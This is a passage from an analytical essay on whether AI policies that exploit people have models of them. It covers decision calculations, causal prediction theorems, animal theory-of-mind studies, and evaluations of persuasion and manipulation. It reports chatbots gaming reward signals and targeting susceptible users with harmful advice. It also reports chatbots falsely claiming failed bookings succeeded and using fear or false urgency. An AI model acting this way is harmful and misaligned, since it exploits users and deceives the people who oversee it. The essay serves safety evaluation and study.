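Without a test, the company should choose the broad restriction, which costs 4, because blocking countdowns has an expected cost of 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7. With a perfect test, it would block countdowns if the policy were the fixed-trick one and impose the restriction if it were the general-model one. The expected cost would then be 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.9, so the company should pay up to 4 − 1.9 = 2.1 for the test.

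Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a test raises an alarm for 90% of general-model policies, but also for 20% of fixed-trick ones. The alarm would sound with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, and the company would respond with the restriction. If there were no alarm, it would block countdowns. The probability that the policy is a general-model one and the test misses it is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. The expected cost is 0.41 × 4 + 0.59 × 1 + 0.03 × 20 = 2.83, so this test is worth 1.17.

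Now suppose the further loss is only 2. Blocking countdowns then has an expected cost of 1.6. Even if the company were certain that it had the general-model policy, blocking would cost 3, less than the restriction's 4. The company should therefore block countdowns whatever the test result, so the test is worth nothing. The same is true for any further loss up to 3. Ben and Rita could still disagree factually about which policy they have, but this decision wouldn't depend on it.

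When the loss is 20, the company would gain nothing from learning with certainty which criterion of knowledge is correct. Whatever the answer, the company's chance of having the general-model policy would still be 0.3 and the expected costs would still be 7 and 4, so it would still choose the restriction.

A test for a human model is useful here only because such a model lets the policy find new ways to exploit people. If the system could send only countdowns and plain offers, a policy with a general model of people would have no other way to pressure them once the company had blocked countdowns. There would be no further loss, so the test would have no value. But if training continues after the block, trial and error might produce a new exploit without any human model, and a test that found no model would give false reassurance. The company needs to predict whether people will still be exploited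 after it has blocked the known trick, and looking for a human model is one way to gather evidence about that.

A written rule can make a company's decision depend on what a word means. Suppose the company has established that its policy is the fixed-trick one, so blocking countdowns would be enough to protect customers. But a regulator requires the broad restriction for any system that "knows" about people, and fines companies 10 for not complying. The company's lawyers think the regulator is equally likely to follow either criterion. Blocking countdowns alone would then cost an expected 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6, against 4 for the restriction. Getting a ruling in advance would reduce the expected cost to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5, so the ruling is worth 1.5. As with Chalmers's prize, the money depends on the meaning of a word, so further study of the policy would not help.

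### Whether vocabulary steers designers

These calculations assume that the company has already thought of the general-model policy and given it a probability, but the words designers use may affect whether they think of it at all. Chalmers himself allows for this under the heading "the ethics of terminology", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher C. S. Peirce. The choice of word for a concept might not affect ideal reasoners, but for the rest of us it affects which questions are easy to raise and which inferences seem natural.

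In 1976, Drew McDermott criticised fellow AI researchers for using "wishful mnemonics", names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" for programs and data structures. *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (Paine, 2009) explains that such names describe what a programmer would like the program to do rather than what it does. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) extends the criticism to benchmarks that researchers name after the skills they hope to test. Such benchmarks have led to headlines about computers reading better than people. McDermott's remedy, quoted in the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023), was to rename the program something like "G0034" and see whether it still seemed to understand anything. This is close to the method of elimination. An engineer who labels a signal "tiredness" when it only follows the clock has made the same mistake, and could catch it by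 renaming the signal.

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, makes a similar case about "knows", "believes" and "thinks". People can safely say that a phone thinks it is in the car park, because nobody takes this literally. But language models behave so much like people that the shorthand can mislead, and Shanahan argues that people must keep in mind how the models work to make sound decisions about their safety.

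Refusing to use the word "know" can mislead too. Shanahan also wrote that a simple question-answering system, made of a language model and a short prompt, "knows nothing about that person" who is asking. This may be fair for that system. But Williams and colleagues found that a chatbot learned to pick out the 2% of simulated users who would reward harmful advice, and a designer who assumed that no chatbot knows anything about its users might not check for this. Shanahan later explained in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) that his concern was with how people use words, and that the need for caution about "belief" gradually lessens as systems gain abilities such as taking in images, running code or controlling a robot.

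There is little direct evidence that vocabulary changes what designers do. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, used a language model to find abstracts containing a sentence in which "he" or "she" would fit the system better than "it". Among papers about large language models, the share of such abstracts rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024. Ibrahim and Cheng argue that the assumptions behind this wording narrow research, for instance by encouraging people to evaluate models with exams written for humans. They also credit human comparisons with useful ideas, such as prompting a model to reason step by step. Their count shows that the wording is common, but it can't show that the wording caused any design choice.

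*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) found that, overall, people were no more likely to trust a product when it was described in human terms. The researchers showed 954 members of the public pairs of invented products, one described in human terms and the other in plainer ones. In the first of the two studies, participants chose the product described in human terms about 57% of the time when the description presented it as a thinker, but the researchers concluded that the effect of wording depended heavily on the product. The experiment also measured only which product people said they would trust. Wording could matter more when designers have to imagine how a system might fail.

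The subscription example shows what such an effect could cost. Suppose a designer hears that the policy has "only found what gets rewarded" and never considers that it might have a human model. She blocks countdowns, expecting a cost of 1, but the expected cost is 7, which is 3 more than the restriction's. Another designer hears that the policy "knows how people work" and assumes it has a general model. He imposes the restriction, which happens to be the best choice without a test, but he sees no reason to run a test that could save up to 2.1. If the true probability of a general model were 0.05, his restriction would still cost 4, while blocking countdowns would have an expected cost of 2.

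The word "know" can change a decision by changing which possibilities a designer considers and how likely they seem. That is a reason to use both descriptions when listing risks. A team could ask what the policy might do if it knows people, and what would happen to its one tactic if it doesn't. Before giving each risk a probability, the team should restate it without the contested words. For example, "it knows people" might become "after a ban on countdowns, more than 20% of tired customers will still accept", which the company can test in a trial.

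## What exploitative behaviour leaves open about new situations

A trial like this takes time and exposes some customers to whatever the policy does next. The company already has a long record of which messages the policy sent and who accepted them. But even if the policy has an excellent model of its customers, a year of successfully exploiting tired people is weaker evidence than it may seem that the policy will exploit people in new situations.

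### Predicting a policy with an accurate model

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how well an observer can predict a policy's behaviour under favourable assumptions. They assume that the policy acts on a world model that correctly predicts the effect of every available action in the training environment, and that the policy always takes the action its model predicts will bring the most reward. The observer sees the situations, actions and rewards of training, but not the model, and has to predict what the policy will do after somebody changes the environment.

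The model is causal. It gives each variable as a function of its causes, some of them hidden, so it also predicts what would happen if someone set a variable directly.

Bellot and colleagues' main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Patients fall into five equally common hidden types, and only two of the types have blood pressure at a particular level. In training, A helps two of the five types and B helps three. Doctors then consider using the system for patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to that level. Bellot and colleagues wrote down two causal models that agree on every result in training. In the first, A would help 20% of the patients on the second drug and B would help 80%. In the second, A would help 80% and B only 40%. An AI with the first model would choose B, and an AI with the second would choose A. We can't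 tell from the record which model the AI has, because the models differ only about how patients would respond at a blood pressure they didn't have in training.

Theorem 1 gives the exact condition under which an observer can rule an action out. In its simplest form, where each action either earns a reward or doesn't and the policy gets no further information about the case, the policy will not choose action d* in situation z if there is another action d for which

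P(reward and z, with d) + P(no reward and z, with d*) − 1 > 0.

The left side is the smallest advantage that d could have over d* in any model that fits the record. If no alternative action makes it positive, some model that fits the record still favours d*. In the medical example, it is −0.4 for ruling out A and −0.8 for ruling out B, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

### The theorem applied to the subscription offers

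Suppose that 90% of the company's customers read its offers on a phone and 10% on a laptop, whichever offer they get. On both devices, 80% accept the late-night countdown and 20% accept the plain offer. The company then decides to deliver offers only to phones. An observer can rule out the plain offer if

P(accepted and phone, with countdown) + P(refused and phone, with plain offer) − 1 > 0.

This comes to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.44, so a policy that meets the assumptions will not send plain offers. If the company moves everyone to laptops instead, the sum is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 − 1 = −0.84, so the policy might send either message.

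The difference comes from the customers who have to switch. The record shows how phone readers respond on phones, but not how laptop readers would respond on phones. At worst, they would all refuse the countdown and accept the plain offer. The countdown would still lead by 44 points, with 72% against 18% + 10% = 28%. When everyone moves to laptops, 90% of customers have to switch, so the countdown might get as little as 8% and the plain offer as much as 92%. With these acceptance rates, the observer can rule out the plain offer only if the new situation covered more than 62.5% of training.

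The observer needs this caution even though the acceptance rates were the same on both devices, because people choose their own devices and equal rates can hide a difference between the people. Laptop readers might be office workers who accept countdowns because they are busy, while phone readers accept them because they are tired and the button is under their thumb. If those phone readers had to use a laptop, they might not accept at all. Bellot and colleagues show that an observer can narrow the range by assuming that certain hidden causes are absent. If nothing hidden connected people's choice of device with their responses, the 80% and 20% would still hold when people switched devices, and the observer could rule out the plain offer on laptops too. The sales record can't show whether that is true, but the company could find out by assigning devices at random.

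The calculation also requires records of both offers. After training, the policy sent almost nothing but countdowns, so a company that kept only the records from that period wouldn't know how many customers refuse a plain offer. It would need the earlier records, from when the policy was still trying different messages.

So far the observer has known exactly what would change. Theorem 3 covers a policy that learns that some variable is about to change, but not how. The observer can't rule out any action, whatever the record contains. The smallest possible advantage is −1, as it would be with no record. Partial information helps only a little. In another version of the medical example, the observer knows that 90% of the new patients will have the relevant blood pressure, compared with 40% in training, but doesn't know why. The bounds are −0.55 and −1, and both treatments remain possible. Changes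 in how people behave are often this poorly specified. If a newspaper explains how countdown offers work, some customers will become warier, but nobody can say in advance which ones or by how much.

### What the ascription adds to the prediction

These theorems start by granting more than most people mean when they say that a policy knows its customers. The policy has a model of how customers respond, the model is exactly right in training, and the policy acts on it. Its next message can still be unpredictable, because the ascription covers the customers it was trained on and the prediction concerns customers in circumstances that neither the policy nor the observer has seen. (Bellot and colleagues add that their causal models only have to represent the policy's decisions. They make no claim about its actual internal workings, so their assumption doesn't by itself satisfy the representational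 criterion.)

The fixed-trick policy falls outside the theorems because it doesn't compare what a model predicts for each message. It will send countdowns to laptops just as it did to phones. An observer who knew the company had this policy could therefore predict its messages confidently in cases where Theorem 1 rules out nothing. But the sales record doesn't show which policy the company has, so the company would still have reason to pay for a test.

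Even with the fixed-trick policy, the company can't tell from its record how many people the policy will exploit. If everyone moves to laptops and gets a countdown, the company can conclude only that between 8% and 98% will accept. The 8% comes from people who already read on laptops, and the rest depends on how the other 90% react. There is some evidence that such reactions vary. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) reports that compliance with manipulative messages changed when the messages appealed to authority, urgency or what other people do, even on comparable tasks. The paper suggests that vulnerability may depend on the interaction rather than being a fixed trait of the user.

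The bounds may also be optimistic, because Bellot and colleagues assume unlimited data and no feedback loops. The subscription policy has a limited record, and its customers can learn from the messages it sends them. The bounds widen further if the policy's model is only approximately right. In the medical example, allowing a modest error lowers them from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88.

### How much success requires a model

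Bellot and colleagues assume that a policy has a world model and ask what that model will make it do. Other researchers have proved that a policy with certain capabilities must have a world model. If a system exploits people in enough different ways, these proofs might show that it has a human model.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent's decisions remain nearly as good as possible under a large enough set of changes to its environment, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from those decisions. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have all received some treatment. To make good decisions there without retraining, the doctor must know roughly how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

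Richens and Everitt's proof applies only to an agent that copes with changes to every relevant variable in the environment, and with random mixtures of these changes, though the agent may be told which change has happened. The subscription policy would have to choose good messages when all its customers are rested, when they have all just been paid, and when a random half of them have read the newspaper article. So far it has done well in one environment. The proof also covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, such as classifying an image. A countdown works by hurrying the customer, who is part of the environment, so selling subscriptions probably isn't such a task. Richens and Everitt expect their result to extend to tasks like this but did not prove it.

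*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that can pursue many goals in one environment, using a method that amounts to making the agent bet. Suppose a much more versatile sales agent accepts instructions. An observer tells it to send ten countdowns and, before it starts, to commit to getting either at most k acceptances or more than k. The observer repeats this for every k from 0 to 10. If each countdown has an 80% chance of success, the chance of at most seven acceptances is 32% and the chance of at most eight is 62%. A good agent will therefore bet on "more than k" up to k = 7 and on "at most k" from k = 8. The observer can infer from this switch that the agent's behaviour reflects an acceptance rate of about 80%, without looking inside the agent.

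Their Theorem 1 makes this precise. Let P be the true probability that an action leads to a certain result, and let P̂ be the observer's estimate. If the agent can handle goals with up to n steps, and its chance of success is never less than 1 − δ times the best possible, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within 0.19 of the truth for an agent that can handle 11-step goals, and within 0.06 for one that can handle 101-step goals. The proof uses only a small set of these either-or bets, so the agent doesn't have to succeed at every goal. In simulations with 20 states and 5 actions, the researchers recovered accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

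Later work has weakened the conditions of the 2025 theorem, which applies only to agents that never act at random and can see the whole state of their environment. A salesman cannot see the whole state of a customer. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions and requires a smaller range of goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that it is enough for an agent to do well on average over a suitable set of tests.

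None of this applies to a policy that only tries to get the next acceptance. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be perfect at goals concerning only the immediate result of its action without its behaviour putting any useful limit on these probabilities. A policy's preference for countdowns shows at most that customers accept them more often than plain offers, which would be true whether the rates were 80% and 20% or 2% and 1%. Nayebi points out that even a constant policy, which does the same thing every time, can be good enough for such goals, and the fixed-trick policy is very nearly constant.

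The agent's goals must also involve people. As Nayebi notes, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test. An agent could win at every board game and run a power station without any model of people. A chatbot that can teach, negotiate with and comfort people over long conversations comes closer to meeting the conditions, and it would be surprising if it had no such model. The evidence for the model would be the range of things the chatbot can do with people, and one very effective way of exploiting them would add little.

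Even broad success at pursuing goals doesn't show that a policy has learned every relevant fact about people. Suppose that lonely customers tend to use the company's app late at night. A policy that correctly predicts what follows each of its own actions could pursue any goal with these customers, whether loneliness causes the late-night use or the reverse. But the direction of causation matters if the company closes the app at night. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the old one. So a system's success with many kinds of persuasion is weaker evidence of how well it would exploit people in new circumstances than success in many kinds of circumstances would be.

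The theorems show that the policy's behaviour contains the information in a world model, which doesn't quite establish the representational criterion either. An enormous table with the right action for every goal and situation would satisfy the theorems, though Li and colleagues would not say the table had a model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't show that the agent uses its model, for example to plan, and make no deeper claims about what it knows.

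### Two cases of training on approval

Researchers rarely have proofs about real systems, so they have to judge from an exploit's behaviour whether it is a fixed trick or reflects a general model. The behaviour in two chatbot experiments seems to lie at different points between these extremes.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a Meta chatbot partly on users' "Love" reactions, which are hearts that users attach to about one reply in a thousand. They first trained a reward model on a million replies, 100,000 of them with hearts, to predict whether a reply would get one. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to this prediction (0, 0.1 or 0.3) alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, randomly assigned users sent each version at least a million prompts. Compared with the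 version that had no Love reward, users gave hearts 9.7% more often at a weight of 0.1 and 28% more often at 0.3.

The chatbot had also started saying goodbye more often. The word "bye" appeared in 0.72% of replies from the version without the Love reward, in 2.0% with the lower weight and in 2.8% with the higher one. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. With the higher weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye when the conversation wasn't ending. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it wished them well and said goodbye repeatedly.

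This looks very much like a fixed trick. A person who understood why people send hearts at the end of a conversation wouldn't expect one for answering gibberish with a goodbye. The chatbot had picked up goodbyes because they went with hearts in the data, and it used them even where nobody had a reason to send a heart. It had learned to get high scores from the reward model, which had made the same mistake first.

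However, the trick probably explains little of the 28% gain. Even if every extra "bye" doubled a reply's chance of a heart, raising the share of such replies from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase the Love rate by only about 2%. The researchers also noticed a more cheerful tone, and the largest gains were in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. A cheerful tone could be another simple habit, or it could depend on an estimate of what each user would like to hear. The study's numbers don't distinguish between these, so finding one obvious trick isn't evidence that a system has no better method.

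The chatbot in Williams and colleagues' study, which singled out susceptible users for harmful encouragement, seems to rely less on a fixed trick. When the researchers showed it two users who differed only in their character traits, it encouraged the susceptible one and gave the other proper advice. It could still pick out susceptible users when their descriptions didn't call them gullible.

A policy can single people out without having a detailed model of them, though. "Encourage users whose profile suggests that they depend on the chatbot" is a fixed trick with a condition, much like "send countdowns after eleven at night". A language model had written all the profiles from a few templates, so the susceptible users' descriptions may have shared recognisable features.

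Two other results are more suggestive. The harmful behaviour consistently carried over to related topics that the chatbot hadn't been trained on, and often to quite different kinds of conversation. When the researchers removed harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot in the ticket-booking task stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. But it learned to talk users out of booking instead, as one would fear from a policy with a general model of people. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

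Both results also have simpler explanations. Training may have made the chatbot more willing to say whatever pleases users, and that tendency would carry over to new topics without any model of the particular user. Language models also played the users throughout, so the new conversations differed less from training than they might seem to. The chatbot learned to talk people out of booking during training, where it could have found the tactic by trial and error. The experiment doesn't show that it already had another method when the researchers blocked its first one.

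A chatbot could also keep the behaviour without showing it in new situations. Williams and colleagues gave their chatbots standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Training on user feedback often made no difference to the scores, even when every simulated user had rewarded harmful replies. When only 2% had done so, the scores were no different from those of the original model. The tests didn't contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. To find out how far an exploit extends, a designer has to choose new situations in which a fixed trick and a model of people would lead to different behaviour.

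### How animal researchers tested for more than cues

Psychologists who study apes have worked on this problem since 1978, when David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees understand that others have minds. A chimpanzee that reacts to what another animal can see may have some idea of seeing, or it may only have learned that animals facing a piece of food tend to take it.

In experiments that Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy published in 1996, young chimpanzees could beg for food from either of two people, only one of whom could see them. They chose correctly when one person faced them and the other had her back turned. But they begged just as readily from a person with a bucket over her head as from one holding a bucket beside her head. Some improved with practice, which suggested that they were learning which visible features went with getting food.

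Brian Hare, Josep Call, Michael Tomasello and a colleague got a different result in 2000 by making chimpanzees compete. A low-ranking chimpanzee and a dominant one faced each other across a room with two pieces of food, one of them behind a barrier that hid it from the dominant animal. The low-ranking chimpanzees went for the hidden piece more often. Chimpanzees had done badly when they had to beg and well when they had to compete, so failing a single test is weak evidence that an ability is missing, including when a policy fails one test of transfer.

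Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk objected that even the successes proved little. A chimpanzee could get the hidden food by following a rule such as "avoid food that a dominant animal has been facing". If it instead understands that the dominant sees the food, it must still notice the same posture and expect the same behaviour. The second explanation only adds a thought about seeing between those two steps. Both explanations predict the same choices, so more experiments of this kind can't decide between them. The sales record has the same problem, since it fits both a rule about the hour and a rule about tiredness.

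In 1998 the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed an experiment that could separate them. A chimpanzee first tries on two pairs of goggles that look the same except for their colour. It can see through only one pair. Later it meets two people, each wearing one of the pairs, and chooses which one to ask for food. It has never watched anyone else behave in either pair, and neither colour has ever led to a reward, so no rule learned from other people's behaviour favours one colour. To choose correctly, it has to apply what it learned about its own seeing to somebody else.

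Fumihiro Kano, Christopher Krupenye and colleagues tested this principle in 2019. Apes first explored a barrier that looked solid from a distance. Up close, it was solid for some apes and see-through for others. All the apes then watched films in which an object was moved while a man was behind a barrier that looked the same. By tracking the apes' eyes, the researchers found that only those whose barrier had been solid expected the man to look for the object in its old place. Both groups saw the same films, so the difference must have come from the apes' own experience.

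The philosopher Robert Lurz has pointed out that an ape could still learn from experience that such a barrier blocks the line between eyes and objects, and then apply a rule about lines of gaze without any concept of seeing. But whatever we call this ability, an ape that has it is no longer limited to the cues it was trained on.

Researchers could test a chatbot like that of Williams and colleagues in a similar way. They would first stop its training, so that it couldn't learn a new exploit by trial and error during the test. Then they would tell it that users marked "teal" have agreed with the last ten things anyone told them, while users marked "amber" have checked every claim. They would show it pairs of users whose messages and profiles were identical apart from the mark, and swap the meanings of the colours in half the tests. If the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour only in users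 whose colour meant that they were easily led, past rewards for responding to the colours couldn't explain it, because there would have been none. Unlike a trial of persuasion, this test needs no real people.

Someone in Povinelli's position could reply that the chatbot had merely translated "teal" into a description it already had a rule for. Even if so, a designer would have learned that a filter removing every known sign of gullibility from users' profiles wouldn't protect them, because the chatbot could work out who was susceptible from signs nobody had thought to list.

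## Capability evaluation: testing effects on people or knowledge of people

AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. To find out whether a model could exploit people, an evaluator can run an outcome test, letting the model interact with people and measuring whether they change their beliefs, choose differently or spend money. In a knowledge test, the evaluator instead asks the model questions about people, such as what a character in a story believes or how a customer would react to an offer, so the model can pass without influencing anyone.

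An outcome test and a knowledge test can give different results. The general-model policy at the subscription company would do very well in an outcome test, but it would fail any ordinary knowledge test because it can't answer questions. A language model trained on every book on selling might answer all the questions but fail to sell any subscriptions.

### Success when the model tries

Evaluators usually say they are testing what a model can do. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, try to define this. Roughly, a model can do X if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever it "tries". The conditions include the wording of the prompt and the method for picking each word of the output. A model "tries" to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X, which implies nothing about what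 the model wants. To check this, Harding and Sharadin suggest testing whether the output changes when the evaluator changes something that matters to X, but not when she changes something that doesn't.

In one example, a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers correctly, but it would still answer 57 if the user changed 23 to 24. It therefore wasn't trying to add, and its correct answer is no evidence that it can.

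Suppose X is exploiting tiredness. The fixed-trick policy sends a countdown to a customer who is wide awake at midnight and the plain offer to one who is exhausted at three in the afternoon. It therefore fails both halves of the check, while the general-model policy passes both. The evaluator can tell the two policies apart this way without ascribing knowledge to either.

Harding and Sharadin also recognise abilities specific to a setting. They imagine Kevin, who can't in general tell Ming vases from forgeries. If he has memorised every vase an auctioneer will show him, he can still do the auctioneer's job. Similarly, the fixed-trick policy can exploit tired people at a company whose customers are always tired at midnight.

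An evaluator can establish an ability of this limited kind just by counting successes. A general ability takes more evidence, but the definition doesn't require an internal model of people. Harding and Sharadin accept that someone whose rule of thumb was right about every vase would be able to detect forgeries. But the evaluator has to decide which changes matter. She won't think of testing a wide-awake customer at midnight unless she suspects that the policy might be responding to tiredness, and "it knows that tired people say yes" is a natural way to put that suspicion. Behaviour may also not show what an output is directed at, in which case Harding and Sharadin think evaluators may have to look inside the model.

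### Predicting people and acting on the prediction

The best-known tests of knowledge about people come from developmental psychology. In an experiment published in 1983, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children about a boy who puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it. A child who says the boy will look in the cupboard understands that the boy has a false belief. Psychologists call the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel "theory of mind".

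Some researchers concluded that language models had picked up this ability as a by-product of learning from text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, recounts that others quickly contested the claim. In 2023, for instance, the psychologist Tomer Ullman gave a model a story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Although the bag was transparent, the model predicted that a person looking at it would expect chocolate. The survey also describes a later test, with balanced questions that were not in the models' training data, on which GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B scored only slightly above chance. Both models date from 2024, and current ones may do much better.

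Even a perfect score might not tell us much about what a model will do. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, which is the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, which is the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. With people we take it for granted that the two go together. The researchers measure literal theory of mind by how often a model's predictions are right. For functional theory of mind they use regret, the reward that the model misses by not responding in the best way. If r is the model's reward in a given round and r* is the reward that the best response would have brought, then

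regret over T rounds = (r*₁ − r₁) + (r*₂ − r₂) + … + (r*_T − r_T).

Language models played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win scored 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A player who knows the opponent's move can score 1 every round. Choosing at random scores 0 on average, a regret of 1 per round.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret per round if it had acted on its predictions |
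|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program with a table | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |

Llama-2 70B could predict its opponent's next move but played almost as if it could not. The program that adapted best kept a table of moves and rewards and had nothing one would call a theory of mind.

These are old models, and an opponent that always plays rock is a poor stand-in for a customer. The 2026 survey still describes a gap between what models predict and what they do, but it relies on Riemer and colleagues' work for this, so it doesn't show how large the gap is in current models. The experiment does show that a model can score high on one kind of test and very low on the other.

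Riemer and colleagues conclude that evaluators should measure adaptation, whether or not a system has an explicit model of other minds. One of their reasons is that learning methods with and without such a model can produce the same range of behaviour. This is true of the methods, but an evaluator needs to predict what one particular policy will do. The two subscription policies, for example, would stop behaving alike if countdowns stopped working.

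### What changes people's minds

Experiments with real people give some idea of how much a system gains from information about them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models. The researchers instructed the model to persuade the person of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

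Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring a model to the person it was talking to made it only slightly more persuasive, adding 0.43 percentage points on average and never more than one point. They tried giving the model the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, training it on conversations that came with personal details such as age and political party, and using all this information to select its replies.

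The model's instructions made more difference. When instructed to concentrate on facts and evidence, it moved opinions by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points it achieved when instructed only to be as persuasive as it could. Some instructions based on the psychology of persuasion, such as reframing the issue in terms of moral values, did worse than the basic one. Further training for persuasion raised the effect by as much as 51%. The successful method used a reward model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one the reward model scored highest. This raised the effect of the small model Llama-3.1-8B from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of the much larger GPT-4o.

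That reward model is a human model, since it predicts how people react and the system uses its predictions to choose what to say. Knowledge of people may therefore still be useful for persuasion. The experiments suggest that predicting what moves people in general helps more than having facts about the individual, the opposite of what people worried about "microtargeting" would expect. Even this comparison is slightly biased against personalisation, because a model without a file on someone can still pick up a good deal about them in a nine-minute conversation.

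A theory-of-mind test would also have missed the most important tactic, which was making many checkable claims. Models tended to be more persuasive when they made more of these claims, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of additional opinion change. Accuracy often fell as a result. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. An evaluator looking for psychological cunning might not have thought to test whether people are persuaded by many claims that they have no time to check.

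### A trial of manipulation

Changing someone's mind with true facts isn't exploitation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) studied influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. The Google DeepMind researchers tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, in conversations about public policy, investment and health.

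About a third of the participants read a set of cards that favoured one side. The others chatted with the model, which had a hidden goal, such as getting them to put more money into the riskier of two funds. For half of these people, the model's instructions told it to use manipulative cues such as appeals to fear or false urgency. For the other half, they gave it the goal without mentioning the cues, and told it not to deceive. Afterwards, participants could back their new opinion with money, for instance by giving up part of a $3 bonus to support a campaign group. (The groups and funds were invented, and the researchers explained this at the end.)

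In the policy conversations, the model used manipulative cues in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to and in 8.8% when it wasn't, but the two groups of participants didn't differ significantly on any outcome. In the investment conversations, instructing the model to manipulate made people more likely to strengthen an opinion they already held, but no more likely to switch sides or to invest their bonus. People whose conversations included appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's position, although this may be because the model appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

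Counting manipulative cues measures neither a model's effects on people nor its knowledge of them. These results suggest that it can't replace measuring what happens to people, even though it needs only transcripts, which another language model can read at little expense. Evaluators also can't simply replace the people with simulated users. When Akbulut and colleagues generated artificial conversations, the model used manipulative cues more often than it had with real participants.

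Even among the outcome tests, success in one area was a poor predictor of success in another. Relative to the cards, the model was most effective on investment and least effective on health. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

### Why answers may be a poor guide to agents

Companies increasingly deploy language models as agents, using software to connect them to tools, a memory and a stream of incoming information. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a model's answers to questions are weak evidence of what such an agent will do. A typical questionnaire describes a situation in a few sentences and offers a handful of possible answers. An agent in the same situation would get a jumble of emails, chat messages and files, and would have to work out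 which facts mattered. It could take many more actions and would have to deal with the results.

An evaluator who relies on a questionnaire assumes that the model's answers also hold for the agent, and that the agent's behaviour in one situation carries over to others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young focus on the first assumption. They call their evidence against it preliminary and leave the question open.

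The argument concerns tests of how a model tends to behave and excludes tests of capability, but part of it applies to knowledge tests too. The story about the chocolate states that the boy was out of the room, whereas a sales agent would have to infer from an order for nappies and a message sent at 3 a.m. that a customer is probably exhausted. A model that answers correctly when the question mentions tiredness might miss it here. It could also do better than its score suggests, because an agent with a year of somebody's messages may notice a weakness that no test question covers.

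### What developers' thresholds measure

Some developers have specified which capabilities would lead them to add safeguards. Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In September 2025, it announced one for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025), and a representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Under the April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, to an extent that could reasonably be expected to contribute to severe harm. Google still labels the level exploratory.

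This definition concerns effects on people and would apply equally to a fixed trick and a general model. Neither the definition nor the published measurements give a figure for a substantial change. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covered harmful manipulation, and Akbulut and colleagues later described the methods and results in more detail. The results show that Gemini 3 Pro often changed people's minds more than a set of cards did, but somebody still has to judge how far that is from harm on a severe scale.

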